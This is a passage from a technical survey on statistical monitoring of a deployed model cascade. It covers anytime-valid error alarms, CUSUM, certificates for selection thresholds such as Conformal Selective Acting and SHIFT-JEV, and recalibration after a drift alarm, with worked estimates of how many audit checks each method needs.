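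### Alarms for excess errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should ignore harmless changes. Their test computes an upper confidence bound on the model's error on the original data and an anytime-valid lower bound on its error on live data. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. Labels can arrive late or in batches. An operator with a fixed error limit, such as 5%, can compare the live bound with that limit instead.

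In one experiment, they distorted pictures of handwritten digits and tested whether a network's error had risen by more than 10 points. Of these distortions, only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, though it arguably affects human readers the least. In another, they added fog to photographs and tested whether the coverage of prediction sets had fallen by more than five points. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm. An exchangeability alarm could also have responded to the milder changes.

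For the running example, we can calculate how long the betting test takes with an alarm at 20. If a share q of accepted answers is wrong and the operator chooses the best stake for that q, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

q ln(q/0.05) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.95)

per check. Dividing ln 20, which is about 3.0, by this rate gives the approximate number of checks. At 3% auditing, the first drift leaves about 158 checks a day, because the cascade accepts fewer answers, and the second leaves 198.

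| Drift | Selective error | Best stake | Stake chosen for the other drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hard messages | 7.1% | 700 checks (4.4 days) | 1,640 checks (10.4 days) |
| More errors on routine messages | 9.1% | 210 checks (1.1 days) | 256 checks (1.3 days) |

The operator doesn't know the new error rate in advance, so can't be sure of choosing the best stake. The last column suggests that choosing a stake for a modest rise is safer. Compared with the best stake, one chosen for 7.1% delays the alarm by only a few hours if the true rate is 9.1%, while one chosen for 9.1% delays it by six days if the true rate is 7.1%. These delays are averages, and a particular alarm could come much sooner or later.

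Larger increases in error are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same relationship. In the table, the error exceeds the limit by 2.1 points in the first drift and 4.1 in the second, and the second needs 70% fewer checks. A rise from 3.6% to 4.9% would not count as harmful because it stays within the limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the same kind of test to detect harmful changes sooner.

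The table assumes that the wealth is 1 when the drift begins. With a stake chosen for 7.1%, the wealth typically falls by a factor of six each day on the original traffic. After a week of that traffic, detecting the second drift would take about 1,300 checks, or almost seven days instead of 1.3 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has a similar delay when the error rate varies over time, because it then uses the average error since monitoring began. If the service had spent 100 days at 3.6% before the second drift, that average would take 33 days after the drift to pass 5%. The test also needs a confidence bound that allows for a changing error rate in this case, which the betting-based bound doesn't. The wealth calculation above remains valid because it tests a stricter hypothesis, that the error rate is at most 5% at *every* check.

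CUSUM fixes the problem of lost wealth by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The operator then controls how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. An alarm level of 20 is far too low, because it guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 checks apart on average. Guaranteeing an average of at least a year requires a level of about 72,000, the number of checks in a year. With the stake for 7.1%, that level raises the detection time to about 17 days for the first drift and five days for the second.

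That guarantee covers the worst case, in which selective error stays at exactly 5%. At the service's usual 3.6%, false alarms would be much rarer. An operator could simulate traffic at 3.6% and choose a lower level that still gives about one false alarm a year, but the guarantee would no longer hold for error rates closer to 5%.

### Certificates for a running threshold

A certificate reverses the bet, so that right answers increase the wealth and wrong ones reduce it. At the current threshold's true selective error of 3.6%, the wealth would take about 1,400 checks, or seven days, to reach 20 with the best stake. The fixed-sequence test used before launch needs a calibration set of a planned size, but with a certificate the operator can look at the wealth after every check and stop as soon as it is high enough.

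Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, turn this into a rule for choosing the threshold. They designed it for specialist language models in settings such as hospitals, where an automatic verifier checks each answer. The method releases or withholds each answer, and a cascade could escalate the withheld ones.

1. Fix a list of thresholds, 15 in the experiments, and start a separate wealth process at 1 for each.
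2. After each answer, run the verifier and update every threshold that would have released that answer.
3. Certify a threshold when its wealth reaches 2m/δ, where m is the number of thresholds. For m = 15 and δ = 0.1, this is 300.
4. Use the loosest certified threshold. If there isn't one, release nothing.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of released answers that are wrong never exceeds the limit by more than a margin. This margin shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of released answers and includes an allowance for drift.

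The proof requires that looser thresholds never have lower selective error and that drift stays within a declared bound. The basic version never revokes a certificate, so if the running service certified its threshold and the second drift then raised selective error to 9.1%, the method would keep using that threshold. Another version cancels all certificates at planned times, and recertification takes about 100 to 400 rounds each time. A sudden drift between resets can still leave an unsafe threshold in use, so the operator also needs an error alarm.

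The method also needs the verifier to check every answer, including those the method withholds. Without those checks, there would not be enough evidence to certify any threshold looser than the current one. Another version checks only some of the answers and uses inverse-probability weighting. When it audits 3% of answers, certification can take up to 33 times as many answers as it would with full checking.

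For the running example, the higher target of 300 raises the best case from 1,400 checks to about 2,650, or 13 days. With the stakes that Khosravi and Huo recommend, certifying the current threshold would take roughly 28,000 checks, or 143 days of audits. Their formula allows for far more variation than occurs at low error rates, so the stakes are about a twentieth of the best size here. An automatic verifier that checked all 6,600 accepted answers a day would need only about four days. Khosravi and Huo prove that the method is as fast as possible only up to a constant factor, which is about ten here.

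The experiments testing the method under drift used 16 difficult orderings of questions from two benchmarks, one medical and one mathematical. The orderings were based on confidence scores, and each was run ten times.

| Method | Orders with any violation | Orders with nothing released |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
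| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In the paper's results, the new method released nothing in nine of the 16 cases, although the abstract says it kept releasing answers in every case. In the other seven, it released answers and met the limit. Adaptive conformal inference, by comparison, guarantees only a long-run average, so it can exceed the limit at times without breaking its guarantee.

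The count of violations is also lenient, because it excludes the period before a method has released 500 answers. In a separate live test on mathematics questions with a 40% limit, the method's error rate peaked at 57.7% after that period, yet the paper records no violations in 20 runs because it allows for the margin in the theorem. A fixed threshold's error rate peaked at 44.4%, and the paper records violations in 12 of 20 runs. A margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers doesn't seem to explain why the method with the higher peak has fewer violations.

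Low error limits were hard to certify even without drift. The method certified a threshold at a 5% limit on only one of eight specialist benchmarks, where the model's overall error was already 5.0%. It released 71.7% of the answers on that benchmark, and 2.6% of the released answers were wrong. Each test stream also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so the method had far more checks than there were distinct questions.

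Xu and colleagues' anytime-valid certificate bounds a different quantity, an average over all queries, so in a cascade it suits the 3% limit on the accepted-error rate but not the 5% limit on selective error. Because the accepted-error loss is monotone, the method doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds. With the best stake and 95% confidence, certifying that the running example's rate of 2.4% is below the 3% limit would take about 4,500 sampled messages, or 15 days at 300 a day.

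The method also chooses which labels to buy. The operator sets a probability of checking each message, and the method again uses inverse-probability weighting. The best probability for each message is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss, which measures how unpredictable the loss is. For accepted messages in the running example, this rule gives the same split between hard and routine answers as the earlier audit. The method can also use the model's own estimate of its error to reduce noise. A poor estimate slows certification but doesn't invalidate it.

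In simulations and on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that choosing labels this way gave less conservative thresholds than checking every example or a random 30%, for the same number of labels. The guarantee requires independent data from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover either drift. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for prediction sets that the operator keeps updating as calibration data accumulate.

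### After an alarm

A change alarm alone is a reason to check more answers, since the change may be harmless. An error alarm is evidence that users are receiving too many wrong answers, so the operator should immediately accept fewer answers.

The safest choice is to escalate everything, which would use an extra 66,000 units a day in the running service. The small model should keep answering in the background, because the operator needs its answers to calibrate the new threshold. Checking some of the large model's answers is also worthwhile, because escalation won't remove the errors if the company has changed its request types and the large model follows the old ones too. In that case, people may have to handle the affected messages.

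Switching to a stricter threshold prepared in advance takes less work. After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two datasets that stand in for drift, so a detected shift can only make the system more cautious. For the running service, the prepared threshold could be set to meet the 5% limit separately on hard and routine messages.

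Saeed and colleagues tested the approach with a 10% limit on selective error, using nine test environments and three random seeds for each model. SHIFT-JEV's learned risk score with a certified threshold exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of the 27 tests, depending on the model. A threshold certified in the same way on the model's highest probability exceeded it in 5 to 15, and the one-answer rule exceeded it in 9 to 14. Choosing a threshold by input type made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the score and the certification data. The certificate covers only the kinds of traffic represented in those data and offers no guarantee for unseen shifts.

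Labelling 1,000 messages at the normal rate of 198 checks a day would take five days and add about 330,000 units in escalation costs. Using more people to finish in one day would cut those added costs to 66,000. The sample should again come from all traffic.

Automatic recalibration without labels is a poor substitute for recalibration with them. After each alarm, Leong weighted the old calibration examples to resemble the new traffic, but the correction failed for three of the four classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma). The program that estimates the weights could tell old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the minimum weight. Equal weights correct nothing, but they produce the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, which would normally indicate good data.

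Leong partly fixed this by compressing each prompt's numerical representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights. On real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a 90% target. Leong didn't test whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the change went beyond the covariate shift that weighting can correct.

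Recalibration after an alarm should use only labels from the current kind of traffic. To find when that traffic began, Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the latest data until it detects a change. A fresh sample is better than the checks that triggered the alarm. An alarm is more likely after an unlucky run of errors, so reusing those checks would tend to make the new threshold too strict.

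If the operator also changes the model, the new version should pass a test before it replaces the old one. SHIFT-JEV accepts an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on held-out data from the new traffic and loses no more than five points on earlier kinds of traffic. This procedure reached 70.5% accuracy with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, beating all the other update methods, but with a 4-billion-parameter model its strict acceptance rule left it 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them.

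The cascade can accept the small model's answers again once a threshold passes on the new labels. If none passes, the small model is no longer accurate enough to meet the error limit, and the operator has to keep escalating until a better one is ready. When the cascade resumes, the operator restarts the error alarm with a wealth of 1. With an alarm level of 20, each restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. A service that expects four restarts a year and wants to keep the total chance at 5% therefore needs a level of 100 for every run, including the first.
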